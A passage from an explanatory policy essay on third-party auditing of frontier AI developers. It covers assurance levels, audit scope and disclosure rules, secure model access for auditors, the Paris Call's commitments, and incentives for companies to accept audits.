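The Common Criteria shows how buyers can misread assurance levels. Some assume that level 4 is better than level 2, according to *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* by Corsec, a consultancy. Corsec describes an "arms race" that made evaluations slower and more expensive because laboratories had to review more evidence. The extra evidence justifies more confidence, but only in the functions the vendor chose to claim.

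AI companies could easily advertise in the same way. Auditors would often let a company fix problems before publishing the results. This is good for safety, but most published conclusions would then probably be favourable. The level might become the most visible difference between two companies, and "AAL-2 audited" would look good on a website even if the audit covered very little.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, exclusions, level and conclusions. The auditor would confirm that any summary the company publishes is fair. An audit's conclusions would lapse when something important changes, such as the model or its safety settings. To stop auditors from merely working through a checklist, an "auditor of auditors" would inspect their work and could withdraw their accreditation.

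These rules are sensible, but the most important one depends on an institution that doesn't exist yet. Until it does, buyers should treat a level reported without a scope and a conclusion as advertising.

### Access that depends on goodwill

The higher levels require companies to show outsiders almost everything, and companies have legitimate reasons to resist. A leaked model could be worth billions to a competitor and dangerous if criminals got hold of it. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already had research stolen.

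They reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict controls. Auditors could work on the company's premises, and each could be shown only part of the sensitive information. Cryptography might eventually let a company prove a fact about a model without revealing the model itself. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that hides the model from the tester and the tests from the model's owner, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. The ordinary precautions are convincing for AAL-2, but the technology for AAL-4 is still mostly a research plan.

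Secure access helps only if companies agree to give it. The AI Security Institute, one of the strongest public testers, has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. But it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

The Paris Call, a declaration that governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, leaves this problem largely unsolved. Developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). A company that allows little outside testing today could therefore argue that it need not allow more. The signatories separately commit to following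 safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. This promise is stronger, but its value depends on which standards the authorities choose.

Some flexibility is reasonable, and Brundage and colleagues also want the depth of an audit to depend on the risk. But the declaration doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, and it sets no shared risk limits. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Government.nl lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including the UK, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The US, China, Google and Meta aren't on the list.

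Brundage and colleagues propose two ways to deal with a company that refuses access. If it withholds information during an audit without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors can. This gives companies a reason to cooperate once an audit has begun, but not to agree to one. To encourage them to agree, governments could refuse to buy AI for hospitals or defence unless the developer has had an audit at a specified level. Insurers and business customers could make similar demands. A developer that doesn't depend on any of them could still refuse, and Brundage and colleagues accept that it may take a law to make such companies undergo audits.
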